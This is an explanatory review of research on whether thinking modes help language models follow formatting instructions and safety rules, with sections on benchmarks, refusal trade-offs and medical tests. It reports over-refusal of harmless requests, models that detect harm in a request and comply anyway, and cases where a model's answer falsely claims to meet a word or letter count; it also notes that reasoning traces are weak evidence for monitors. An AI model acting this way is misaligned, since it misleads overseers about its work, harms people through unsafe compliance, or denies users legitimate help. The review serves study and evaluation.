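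Senthil Kumar defined the groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so one group was bound to gain and another to lose, and the Qwen3 column can't confirm the theory behind the groups' names. The column for Hunyuan, a separate family of models from Tencent, is a fairer test because the groups were already fixed when they were applied to it. All four Hunyuan models gained on Planning and lost on Precision, even though three improved overall and the fourth didn't change.

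The names are still an imperfect guide to new cases. Instructions to write a set number of paragraphs, sentences or bullet points are all in the Neutral group, even though they require counting, much as a word count does. JSON is also Neutral, despite its very exact form.

Part of the Precision loss is associated with changes in length, since a longer answer has more chances to include a stray comma. With thinking on, the typical answer was noticeably longer only for the smallest model, but occasional very long answers raised the average length for all five. Senthil Kumar therefore also compared only pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, 20% or 30%. The Precision loss shrank from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3, while the Planning gain stayed between 3.6 and 4.7. This check has its own bias, because it discards the pairs whose lengths thinking changed most. The 10%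 limit kept only 24% of the pairs.

Another test casts doubt on the gain for word counts. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal creative-writing benchmark that scores how close each text comes to a target length. Qwen3-32B scored 87.3 with thinking off and 73.5 with it on. IFEval's limits can be one-sided, as in "at least 300 words", and a model can meet such a limit just by writing more. The Planning result is therefore weak evidence that thinking will help a pharmacy's model keep its notes under forty words.

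### Different settings, opposite averages

Yang and colleagues, who developed Qwen3, also ran IFEval with thinking on and off. They used the same strict per-prompt measure, but every model did better with thinking on.

| Model | Senthil Kumar: off → on | Yang and colleagues: off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5 → 59.0 | 68.2 → 72.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0 → 70.6 | 81.2 → 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0 → 73.8 | 83.0 → 85.0 |
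| Qwen3-14B | 76.5 → 76.0 | 84.8 → 85.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2 → 73.9 | 83.2 → 85.0 |

One known difference is that Yang and colleagues sampled tokens partly at random, while Senthil Kumar used greedy decoding, which can make Qwen3 perform worse or repeat itself endlessly when thinking is on. Some of this may have happened in Senthil Kumar's tests, where only 3,868 of the five models' 4,170 constraint results with thinking on came with a valid trace. Repetition would also explain the occasional very long answers. However, decoding is unlikely to be the only difference, because Senthil Kumar's scores are also 6 to 8 points lower than Yang and colleagues' with thinking off.

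Yang and colleagues don't break down their IFEval scores by type of constraint, so their results could contain the same split between Planning and Precision as Hunyuan's. The size of the Precision loss is uncertain, but about 2 points is probably a better guess than 8.5 for a model run with its recommended settings.

Thinking may also help when an instruction goes against a model's habits. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests instructions that conflict with the conventions models learn in training, and Qwen3 models consistently did better on it with thinking on. The paper attributes this to the model having a chance to reconsider its habitual response.

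### When the trace has a plan but the answer doesn't follow it

Senthil Kumar uses the term "execution gap" for cases where a model discusses a rule in its trace and then breaks it. In one case, Qwen3-1.7B had to write two poems with at least 300 words in total. Its trace included a plan to write 150 words for each. The answer ended with "(Word count: 300)" but had only 247 words.

In another case, Qwen3-4B had to write an employee assessment form using the letter "i" fewer than six times. The trace checked the planned headings letter by letter, and the answer ended with a note that the total was five, but it was actually 69. The model failed partly because it didn't carry out its plan and partly because the trace had miscounted, for instance by finding no "i" in "Reliability". In both cases, the model's own count wrongly suggested that it had followed the instruction.

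To see how general this was, Senthil Kumar used a small search model to rate how closely the most relevant passage of each trace matched the constraint. If discussing a rule helped the model follow it, higher ratings should have gone with more passes. The correlation was only 0.15 for Neutral constraints, 0.02 for Planning and −0.05 for Precision. For Planning, the average rating was highest, at 2.82, in the 39 cases where the model passed without thinking but failed with it, compared with 1.28 in the 73 cases where the reverse happened.

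Discussing a rule may still help, despite these numbers. A model may discuss a rule more because it is hard to satisfy, and models break hard rules more often, which could hide a real benefit. The rating also can't distinguish a careful plan from a sentence that merely repeats the rule. A second measure of relevance gave a different result for Precision, with a positive correlation of 0.21. Still, for anyone who monitors a model by reading its traces, a mention of the rule is weak evidence that the answer complies.

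Senthil Kumar also looked for the source of the reversals inside the models, using activation patching. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes numbers, called activations, that represent the text. When a constraint passed in one mode and failed in the other, Senthil Kumar saved the activations from the passing run, then repeated the failing run with those activations substituted in one part of one layer. If the new answer passed, the swap had "restored" the constraint.

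In 52% of the Precision cases but only 31% of the Planning cases, at least one swap fixed the failure. Senthil Kumar suggests that Planning gains depend more on the reasoning the model writes later, which a swap at the reading stage can't supply. The two groups aren't directly comparable, though, because the Precision cases had failed with thinking on and the Planning cases with thinking off.

A more basic problem is that the swap probably changed almost nothing. The switch adds its empty block after the prompt, and each token draws only on earlier text, so the activations for the prompt should be the same in both modes, apart from rounding. Rounding differences can still tip a close choice between two tokens, and the rest of the text may then differ. This would explain why it hardly mattered which part of a layer Senthil Kumar swapped. It might also explain why Precision cases recovered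 more often, since those runs included a long trace with more chances to diverge. If so, the experiment mainly shows that many of the reversals are fragile and reveals little about their source.

### Obedience on mathematical problems

IFEval's tasks are mostly short pieces of writing, which need little reasoning. Fu and colleagues built the MathIF benchmark to test how well models follow constraints when the task itself is hard. Each of its 420 prompts combines a mathematical problem with one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in Chinese or ending with an exact phrase. The problems range from primary-school sums to competition questions. Fu and colleagues presented a later version of the work in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing.

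Of 23 open-weight reasoning models tested, the best, Qwen3-14B, met all the constraints in only 50.7% of prompts. Constraints also made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B's share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B's fell from 71.2% to 54.1%.

Not all of the evidence from Fu and colleagues supports the trade-off they see between reasoning strength and instruction following. Across the 23 models, those that solved more problems generally also met more constraints. The researchers also point out that few responses were both correct and compliant, but weak models would be expected to produce few such responses even without a trade-off. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 31.7% of the constrained problems and met all the constraints in 17.1%. If the two were unrelated, about 5% of its responses (0.317 × 0.171) would be both correct and compliant.

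Their training experiments are more convincing. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on long mathematical solutions and then rewarded it for correct answers. Its average score on mathematical benchmarks rose from 13.6% to 32.8%, but the share of MathIF prompts for which it met every constraint fell from 16.0% to 7.6%.

Later training can reverse such a loss. Yang and colleagues report that after its training in reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 73.0% on IFEval with thinking on. Two further stages, which included rewards for following instructions, raised this to 85.0%, while its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell only from 83.8% to 81.4%. How much of its ability to follow instructions a reasoning model loses therefore depends heavily on what its developer rewards in training.

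### Longer traces, and repeating the constraint

In three models Fu and colleagues examined, responses with longer traces met fewer constraints. Problem difficulty could explain this, since hard problems require longer traces. Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the primary-school problems but on only 18% of the AIME problems.

Two experiments changed response length directly. In the first, the researchers made a small model keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it tried to finish its trace. The share of constraints it met on primary-school problems fell steadily as they went from two additions to eight. In the second, they trained copies of the same model with different limits on response length. The copy limited to about 1,000 tokens met every constraint in 80 of the 420 prompts, while the copy limited to about 8,000 did so in 60. But the copy with the higher limit averaged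 39.8% in mathematics, compared with 28.7% for the other.

Trace length seems to matter less in ordinary writing. In Senthil Kumar's tests, longer traces correlated weakly with fewer passes on Planning constraints and more passes on Precision constraints.

Fu and colleagues suspected that a long trace puts too much text between the constraint and the answer, so they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. The share of prompts on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. If compliance and correctness were independent, the share of responses that were both compliant and correct would have risen from about 31% to 38%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which lost more accuracy and gained less compliance, the same calculation gives a slight fall.

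This can be a bad trade-off in safety-sensitive work even when the combined figure improves, because software can catch a wrong form more easily than a wrong dose. The method also requires adding text to the trace while the model is working, which deployers can normally do only with models they run themselves.

### What is known about leading models

The published tests that compare thinking on and off and break results down by type of constraint cover only open-weight models from 2025. The closest test of leading 2026 models concerns conflicting instructions. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models programming tasks with 12 style instructions, each with its own priority. One might ask for tabs and another for four spaces. The code had to work and follow the highest-priority instruction in every conflict.

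GPT-5.4 succeeded on 15.5% of these tasks with no reasoning and on 60.9% at high effort. This gain is much larger than any in the IFEval comparisons, which fits the idea that thinking helps most when a model has to work out what the instructions require. Two Claude models did worse at low effort than with thinking off, then recovered at medium and high effort. With thinking off, they used the visible answer to work through the conflicts before writing the code. At low effort, they stopped doing this and reasoned in the trace instead.

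Leading models still differ widely in how well they follow exact instructions, too. The research institute Ai2 reports that on IFBench, a test with a wide set of constraints, Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 59%, although it ranked high on a broader index of ability. These scores don't isolate the effect of thinking, and developers have since released newer models. A deployer who can switch thinking off should run its own prompts both ways and score each constraint separately, because it can't tell from a model's general ability or average score which rules the model breaks.

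## Does reasoning about safety rules make a model apply them better?

Unlike a word limit, a safety rule usually takes judgement to apply. Suppose a hospital tells its model to refuse any request that would help someone harm a patient. A nurse asks how much paracetamol would be dangerous for an 18 kg child. The question resembles one that the rule forbids, but the nurse may be treating a child who has swallowed some, and a refusal would delay treatment. Having the model recall the rule and compare it with the request before deciding is meant to help it refuse more harmful requests and allow more harmless ones.

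Testing this takes two measurements. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, and the over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly refuses. A model can bring either rate to zero with no judgement at all, by refusing everything or refusing nothing. A simple way to combine them is Youden's J, the share of harmful requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused:

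$$J = (1 - \text{harmful-compliance rate}) - \text{over-refusal rate}$$

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything, nothing, or requests picked at random scores 0.

J weights the two rates equally, but harmless requests are usually far more common. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests, 20 of them harmful. With a harmful-compliance rate of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 2%, it fulfils 2 harmful requests and refuses about 200 harmless ones. A more cautious version, with rates of 5% and 6%, fulfils 1 harmful request and refuses about 600 harmless ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is.

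### Step-by-step prompts in older models

The first careful test suggested that reasoning does not help models apply safety rules. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested three versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with and without the sentence "Let's think step by step". Three of their four question sets concerned stereotypes, and the right answer in those sets was always that there wasn't enough information. One question asked whether it was more accurate to say that a helpful elderly clerk or a helpful teenage clerk had found an item quickly. When prompted to think step by step, a model chose the elderly clerk, arguing that this version gave "more specific information".

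The fourth set had 200 requests for help with harmful acts. The researchers read the answers and counted how many discouraged the act.

| Model | Discouraged harm, direct | Discouraged harm, with steps |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 19% | 18% |
| text-davinci-002 | 19% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003 | 78% | 25% |

The average loss was 19.4 points, nearly all of it from the newest model. The two older models were not very safe to begin with, so they had little room to get worse. OpenAI had made the newest one safer with better training on human preferences, but adding one sentence to the prompt undid most of that improvement. On the stereotype questions, step-by-step reasoning lowered the share of unbiased answers by an average of 8.8 points across the three models, although the newest model gained about 2 points.

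Shaikh and colleagues also added a written rule to the stereotype prompts, telling the model to treat people equally and to choose the "unknown" option when it lacked information. With the rule, text-davinci-002 gave the unbiased answer 98% to 99% of the time when it answered directly and 83% to 90% of the time when it reasoned step by step. Without the rule, its step-by-step result on one of the three sets was only 53%. For text-davinci-003 with the rule, the two ways of answering differed by only about 1 point. The rule greatly reduced biased answers, but reasoning about it did not improve the results further.

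The rule had an unfair advantage, though, because it described the correct answer to every question in the test. None of the questions deserved a definite answer or a helpful reply, so a model that always declined would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often models decline when they should answer. The models tested are also long obsolete, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason about safety.

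### From judging answers to recalling a policy

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train an assistant to be less harmful without people labelling harmful answers. The assistant wrote two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. A second model, acting as judge, received both answers and one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the answer that a wise and ethical person would more likely give. The judge reasoned step by step before picking an answer. The researchers used these choices to train a third model to score answers, and used its scores as rewards for the assistant.

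Reasoning made the larger judges significantly better at 438 test comparisons of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but it also made them overconfident. A judge usually named the better answer while reasoning, so it then gave that answer a probability close to 100%, and assistants trained on such verdicts gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by limiting every probability to between 40% and 60%, so a probability of 98% became 60%. Although reasoning had improved the judge, people who compared the assistants found that the one trained with a reasoning judge was slightly more harmless but slightly less helpful than the one trained with a judge that did not reason.

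The assistant in that experiment learned from the judge's verdicts and never saw the principles during this training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the policy itself:

1. The developers start with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it a safety-related request together with the relevant part of the policy. The model writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A judge model that can also see the policy filters out poor results.
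3. They delete the policy from the prompts and train the model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge scores new answers against the policy.

OpenAI reports that o1, which it trained this way, improved on both error rates at once. This is good evidence that a model can get better at both, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning, because o1 differed from the comparison models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) in much more than this method. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work in which training on simple reasoning processes gave comparable safety, so the elaborate deliberation may not be what matters.

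A third arrangement keeps the policy in the prompt but has a separate model apply it. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two open-weight classifiers that read a developer's policy and reason about a piece of text before deciding whether it violates the policy. A hospital could change a rule by editing the policy, without retraining, and could use the classifier to check both users' requests and the main model's draft answers.

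A separate classifier also adds its own errors. If the main model refuses 3% of harmless requests and the classifier blocks 2%, between 3% and 5% of harmless requests fail, depending on how much these errors overlap. A harmful request succeeds only if both models miss it, though Kohli's results suggest they will often miss the same ones.

### How early the decision becomes predictable

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that reasoning about safety rules helps a model apply them. The researchers tested four open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, on 2,500 harmful requests and 2,885 harmless ones. They used a vote among four classifiers, including the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, to decide whether each final answer was a refusal.

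The researchers took the last layer's activations at the first token of the reasoning trace, known as that token's hidden state, and trained a probe, a simple formula that weights those numbers and adds them up, to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. They scored the probe on requests it had not seen in training, using AUROC. Take one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it fulfilled, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives the refused one the higher score:

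$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{refused}} > s_{\text{fulfilled}})$$

The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Harmful and harmless requests were scored separately, so a probe couldn't do well just by telling the two kinds apart. The probes' yes-or-no predictions were right 76% to 88% of the time, counting refusals and non-refusals equally. A similar probe that saw only the first word of the trace did little better than chance. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt.

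The later reasoning may still be useful even if the model's answer can be predicted before it. If nine out of ten questions a pharmacist gets have an obvious answer, a colleague can predict most of the replies before the pharmacist has thought about them. Ri and colleagues accept this point, and mention that other researchers could also predict a model's final answer from its early hidden states on easy problems, but much less well on hard ones. They therefore tested whether the reasoning changed anything.

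In one test, researchers sampled eight traces for each request, cut each one off after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length, and generated eight final answers from each cut. If $q$ is the share of those answers that are refusals, $4q(1-q)$ is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. Its average was below 0.2 even at the 20% mark, roughly what a 95-to-5 split gives. They conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first fifth of the trace.

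The measure compares answers generated after cutting the reasoning trace at the same point, so it shows only that a model stopped at 20% of the trace answers consistently. A model that always complied when stopped early and always refused after a full trace would score zero at both points, even though the remaining reasoning reversed every decision.

A second, more direct test used three large commercial models to label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15% to 34% of the traces swung from one side to the other. For each swing, the researchers generated 100 answers from the trace as it stood before the swing and 100 as it stood after. Between 71% and 92% of swings made no statistically significant difference to the answers. About three-quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way.

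With 100 answers on each side, a shift in the refusal rate from 50% to 60% would usually be too small to register, so some of the swings counted as empty probably had a modest effect. When a swing did make a significant difference, it nearly always pushed the answer in the direction that the text suggested. So these models can deliberate about safety in writing, but seldom do. (How far a trace reflects what produced the answer in general is a matter for a later section.)

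### One error traded for the other

Ri and colleagues also compared the models with thinking on and off, sampling 32 answers to each request in each setting. Turning thinking on changed the majority decision for 3% to 30% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request, but it didn't make any model better on both kinds of request. Three models tended to fulfil more requests of both kinds with thinking on, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. Forcing a model to keep thinking past its natural stopping point made little further difference.

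In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency to comply in four Qwen3 models. GPT-4.1 scored the models' responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Harmful responses, thinking off | Harmful responses, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
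| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

The increase was largest in Qwen3-32B, so size didn't prevent the effect. This comparison didn't include harmless requests, so part of the increase may be a tradeoff for fewer false refusals. Yan and colleagues suggest that a long trace shifts the model's reasoning from whether to do what the user asked to how to do it, for example how to write a detailed tutorial. Measurements inside Qwen3-4B fit this account. Its activations clearly separated harmful requests from harmless ones in both settings, but the signals for refusing and complying overlapped within the trace, so the model had apparently detected the harm and complied anyway.

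Training in reasoning can have a similar effect, which Yan and colleagues call reasoning-induced misalignment. They trained eight models on GSM8K math problems, and the share of harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average, although the training data contained nothing harmful. Training on the same questions with a copying task instead of the solutions barely changed the share, so the mathematical reasoning seems to be responsible.

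The kind of reasoning also mattered. The researchers rewrote one set of solutions to include mental shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess, and another set to remove them. All eight models became more harmful after training on the first set, while five became less harmful after training on the second. The solutions were similar in length, so long reasoning isn't harmful in itself. A hospital that trains a small model on its own dose calculations has good reason to repeat its safety tests afterwards.

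Ri and colleagues tested nine proposed methods for making models deliberate better about safety. The simplest, which is close to chain-of-thought prompting, starts the model's trace with "Let's think about safety first." RAPO, one of the training methods, rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request. Each cell in the table gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the over-refusal rate.

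| Model | Unmodified | With the opening sentence | After RAPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% | 34.7% / 35.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 30.7% / 49.1% | 17.7% / 49.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 31.9% / 71.9% | 55.4% / 53.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 22.5% / 48.8% | 44.0% / 67.5% |

None of the nine methods lowered both error rates in any of the four models. Ri and colleagues conclude that such methods mostly move a model along the trade-off between the two errors. This fits the opening sentence's effect on GPT-OSS-20B, whose J stayed at 0.29. But Phi-4-Reasoning's J fell from 0.14 to below zero, which means that it refused harmless requests more often than harmful ones.

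The conclusion is too pessimistic for the other two models. Olmo's J rose from 0.08 to 0.20 with the opening sentence and to 0.32 after RAPO, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 0.07 to 0.18 and then 0.30. Extra caution alone can raise J when a model starts out refusing very little. But under a standard model in which suspicion of harmful and harmless requests follows two bell curves of equal width, it could have raised J to only about 0.10 for Olmo and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. Both models were therefore better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones after RAPO, although Olmo now refused half of the harmless ones. RAPO was designed around Qwen3 and needed changes to run on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, which may help explain why it failed on those two models.

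These rates look alarming because the researchers chose difficult requests. The harmful ones were mostly written to get past a model's safety training, and the harmless ones to look suspicious. Qwen3-8B complied 11.9% of the time on AdvBench, an older set of plainly harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench but only 7.9% of those in XSTest, the set OpenAI used to show that o1 rarely over-refused. A low over-refusal rate on XSTest is therefore limited evidence that a model will answer questions like the nurse's.

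The models had at most 20 billion parameters. The researchers repeated one internal measurement on five more models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and found the same pattern, but they didn't repeat the full set of tests. Nobody has shown that the leading commercial models behave this way. The main comparisons also gave the models no written policy to apply, so they test whether reasoning helps a model use what it has already learned about safety. Reasoning might help more when the prompt includes a rule.

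### Deciding before the trace begins

If thinking often weakens safety, and the outcome is largely predictable before thinking starts, a developer might train the model to make a better decision before it thinks. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called PreSafe.

The method starts with a safer teacher model, which can be the same model with thinking switched off. The researchers record which requests the teacher refuses and train a small classifier to imitate those decisions. The classifier then assigns a probability of refusal to a larger set of requests. During training, an extra component predicts that probability from the reasoning model's hidden states for the request, before the model generates any reasoning. Training updates the model to reduce the component's errors, which pushes the model to represent the danger of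 a request early on. The model also trains on examples that refuse harmful requests at once and reason normally about harmless ones. The extra component is removed after training, so the finished model needs no extra computation to run.

The table gives the share of harmful and harmless requests that six models refused before and after PreSafe. The harmful requests come from StrongREJECT, a standard set, and the 500 harmless ones are ordinary questions and tasks.

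| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 34.0% → 94.6% | 4.0% → 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 47.1% → 92.9% | 4.4% → 7.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | 49.4% → 95.2% | 7.8% → 8.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% → 97.1% | 16.8% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6% → 95.5% | 11.8% → 10.8% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 33.0% → 93.0% | 9.0% → 13.8% |

The two Qwen3 models improved on both harmful and harmless requests, and the others gained far more on harmful requests than they lost on harmless ones. Scores on mathematics and science tests held up in the two models the researchers checked. On a harder set of harmful requests, the six models still complied 14% to 25% of the time, down from a range of 51% to 64%.

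The early decision seems to matter most for those harder requests. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra component and kept only the training examples, the 7B DeepSeek model complied with 11.2% of the StrongREJECT requests, up from 5.4% with the full method. On the harder set, compliance rose from 18.8% to 53.6%.

Refusing about one ordinary request in ten would be a serious fault in a hospital, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that over-refusal remains a problem. But that figure may be too high. In their tests, the unmodified Qwen3-8B refused 11.8% of ordinary requests, while Ri and colleagues found that the same model refused only 6.0% of requests chosen to look suspicious. The two groups used different judges, which probably define refusal differently. The change in refusal rate after training, measured by a single judge, is more informative than the absolute rates.

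PreSafe trains something closer to a reflex than the original goal, which was for a model to work through a difficult case before deciding. This suits requests that are plainly harmful. It is less suited to the nurse's question, where the right answer may depend on who is asking and why, and it can't account for a rule the hospital wrote last week. A deployer who can't retrain the model can get part of the benefit by running a classifier on each request before it reaches the main model.

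### Training on a policy or prompting with one

Most deployers can put a policy in the prompt but can't train it into the model, so they need to know how far results such as o1's apply to them. Deliberative alignment also relies on prompting. In its second step, a model reads the policy, reasons about a request and answers, and the method works only if those answers are often good. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) traces the method to the observation that stronger reasoning models give safer responses when the policy is in the prompt.

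The developers then discard the answers that misapply the policy, train on the rest, and afterwards reward correct decisions over many further requests. Prompting has no equivalent to these steps, so a deployer's users get whatever the model writes the first time. The deployer can restore some of the missing quality control by having a classifier that reads the policy check each draft, but this requires a second call.

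A policy has to be long to cover every situation, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* gives this length as the drawback of keeping the policy in the prompt. Eliav's essay experiment suggests that a long list of rules is also harder to follow, though those rules concerned individual words and didn't require weighing one against another.

Making safety rules more detailed may not help. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compared extensive safety codes with simple codes accompanied by cases. Referring to the extensive codes consistently made models less helpful and only sometimes made them less harmful. Training on simple codes with cases made models safer and reduced over-refusal. That gain came from training, so cases in a prompt may not help as much. Still, a hospital could reasonably try a short rule with two contrasting cases, one where the model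 answers a nurse's question about a toxic dose and one where it refuses to alter a record to hide a dosing error.

Including a safety rule in the prompt and asking the model to reason about it are separate choices. Shaikh and colleagues varied them independently and found that the rule helped but asking for step-by-step reasoning did not. A deployer can repeat the test on a current model, with and without the rule, at both a low and a high thinking setting. The test needs real requests that sound alarming but are harmless, because those are the ones a more cautious prompt can lead the model to refuse wrongly.

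What the rule is about matters too. Developers train their models on policies about general dangers such as violence and crime, and the studies of refusal measure how well models avoid those. No developer has trained a model on one hospital's rule that it must not propose a dose until someone has recorded the patient's allergies. A model could refuse every harmful request in StrongREJECT and still break that rule, because the request for a dose is innocent and is unsafe to answer only because the chart is missing an entry. The experiments on conditional instructions are better evidence for this case, since Qin and colleagues found that trained reasoning helped a model choose the right branch. The hospital still doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement, because ordinary software can withhold the dose until the allergy field is filled in.

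## What has been found in medicine and other fields where errors do harm?

Medicine has more controlled tests of step-by-step prompts than any other field where errors do harm. Early tests used exam questions, and writing out the steps improved results modestly at best. Later tests used real patient records, and in the largest of these, most models did worse when asked to reason first. But studies with narrower questions about records have found gains.

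### Exam questions

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Google's Med-PaLM, one of the first language models adapted to medicine, and compared prompts on Flan-PaLM, the general model behind it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA draws on Indian entrance exams. PubMedQA requires a yes, no or maybe answer to a research question, based on an abstract.

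| Question set | Examples without steps | Examples with steps | Steps, and a vote over 11 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 60.3 | 60.3 | 67.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.5 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| PubMedQA | 79.0 | 77.2 | 75.2 |

Chain-of-thought prompting alone did not improve accuracy on any of the three question sets. Adding a vote across several runs (self-consistency) raised accuracy a lot on MedQA but lowered it on PubMedQA. Agreement between runs also helped identify which answers to withhold. With 41 runs per MedQA question and the 45% of answers with the least agreement withheld, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%. A hospital using the same cutoff would have to handle nearly half its cases by hand.

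Microsoft researchers got more out of written steps with GPT-4. Their method, Medprompt, which Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, describe, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The software discards every case with a wrong answer.
2. For each new question, the software finds the five most similar solved cases and puts them in the prompt.
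3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, Google's specialised medical model. Written reasoning steps added 3.4 points, and the choice of examples and voting across shuffled answer options added 2.2 points each, though these gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the components. Accuracy was also higher with worked examples written by GPT-4 (86.9%) than with examples written by clinicians (83.8%). The filter in Medprompt's first step checks only the final answer, so an example with faulty reasoning can pass.

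Reasoning models soon made most of this prompting unnecessary. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) found that o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. Adding five worked examples lowered its score, but taking a majority vote over several answers still helped on every set of questions. The model also scored 98.2% on a Japanese licensing exam held after its training data ended, so memorised questions can't explain that result.

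By 2026, the best models could answer nearly every question on medical licensing exams correctly. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (Cirkel, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,485 questions that are not freely available online. With one attempt per question and no worked examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 99.3% right on the first of two exams and 98.4% on the second. Asking for reasoning steps before the answer still helped the three models without built-in reasoning.

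Questions with images were harder. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.3% on the first exam's text-only questions and 82.5% on those with images. In the second exam, the text questions that the top models got wrong seemed to be mostly about choosing the right next action under a procedure or rule, and less about recalling facts. Other language models produced this description, so it is tentative, but such questions are closer to a hospital's own rules than the rest of the exam is.

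Chain-of-thought prompting can still make small medical models less accurate. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, a Google medical model, on 4,183 MedMCQA questions. A step-by-step prompt lowered its score from 47.6% to 41.9%, because it corrected 512 wrong answers but introduced errors in 750 that had been right. In one case, the model recognised organophosphate poisoning and named the antidote, atropine, but went on reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse.

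Part of the loss may come from the limit of 256 tokens per response, since the scoring program marked a response wrong if it couldn't find an answer. The effect reversed when the prompt included three examples with answers. These examples lowered the direct score to 35.7%, and adding reasoning steps to them raised it to 40.8%. MedGemma changed its answer 59% of the time when the researchers reordered the options, so it is a poor model for judging whether reasoning helps in medicine generally.

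### Ninety-five models on clinical text

An exam question gives the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph, followed by a few possible answers, whereas a patient record may be long, repetitive and full of abbreviations, and may mention the important fact once. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included identifying a diagnosis, extracting events with all their details, and summarising.

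One prompt asked for only the final answer. The other added an instruction such as "Solve it in a step by step fashion". With the added instruction, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower on average. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 41.0 | 34.5 |
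| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 34.1 | 36.2 |

These scores average accuracy on some tasks with other measures, including how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so they are not percentages of correct answers. The number of shared words can fall when a model words a good summary differently.

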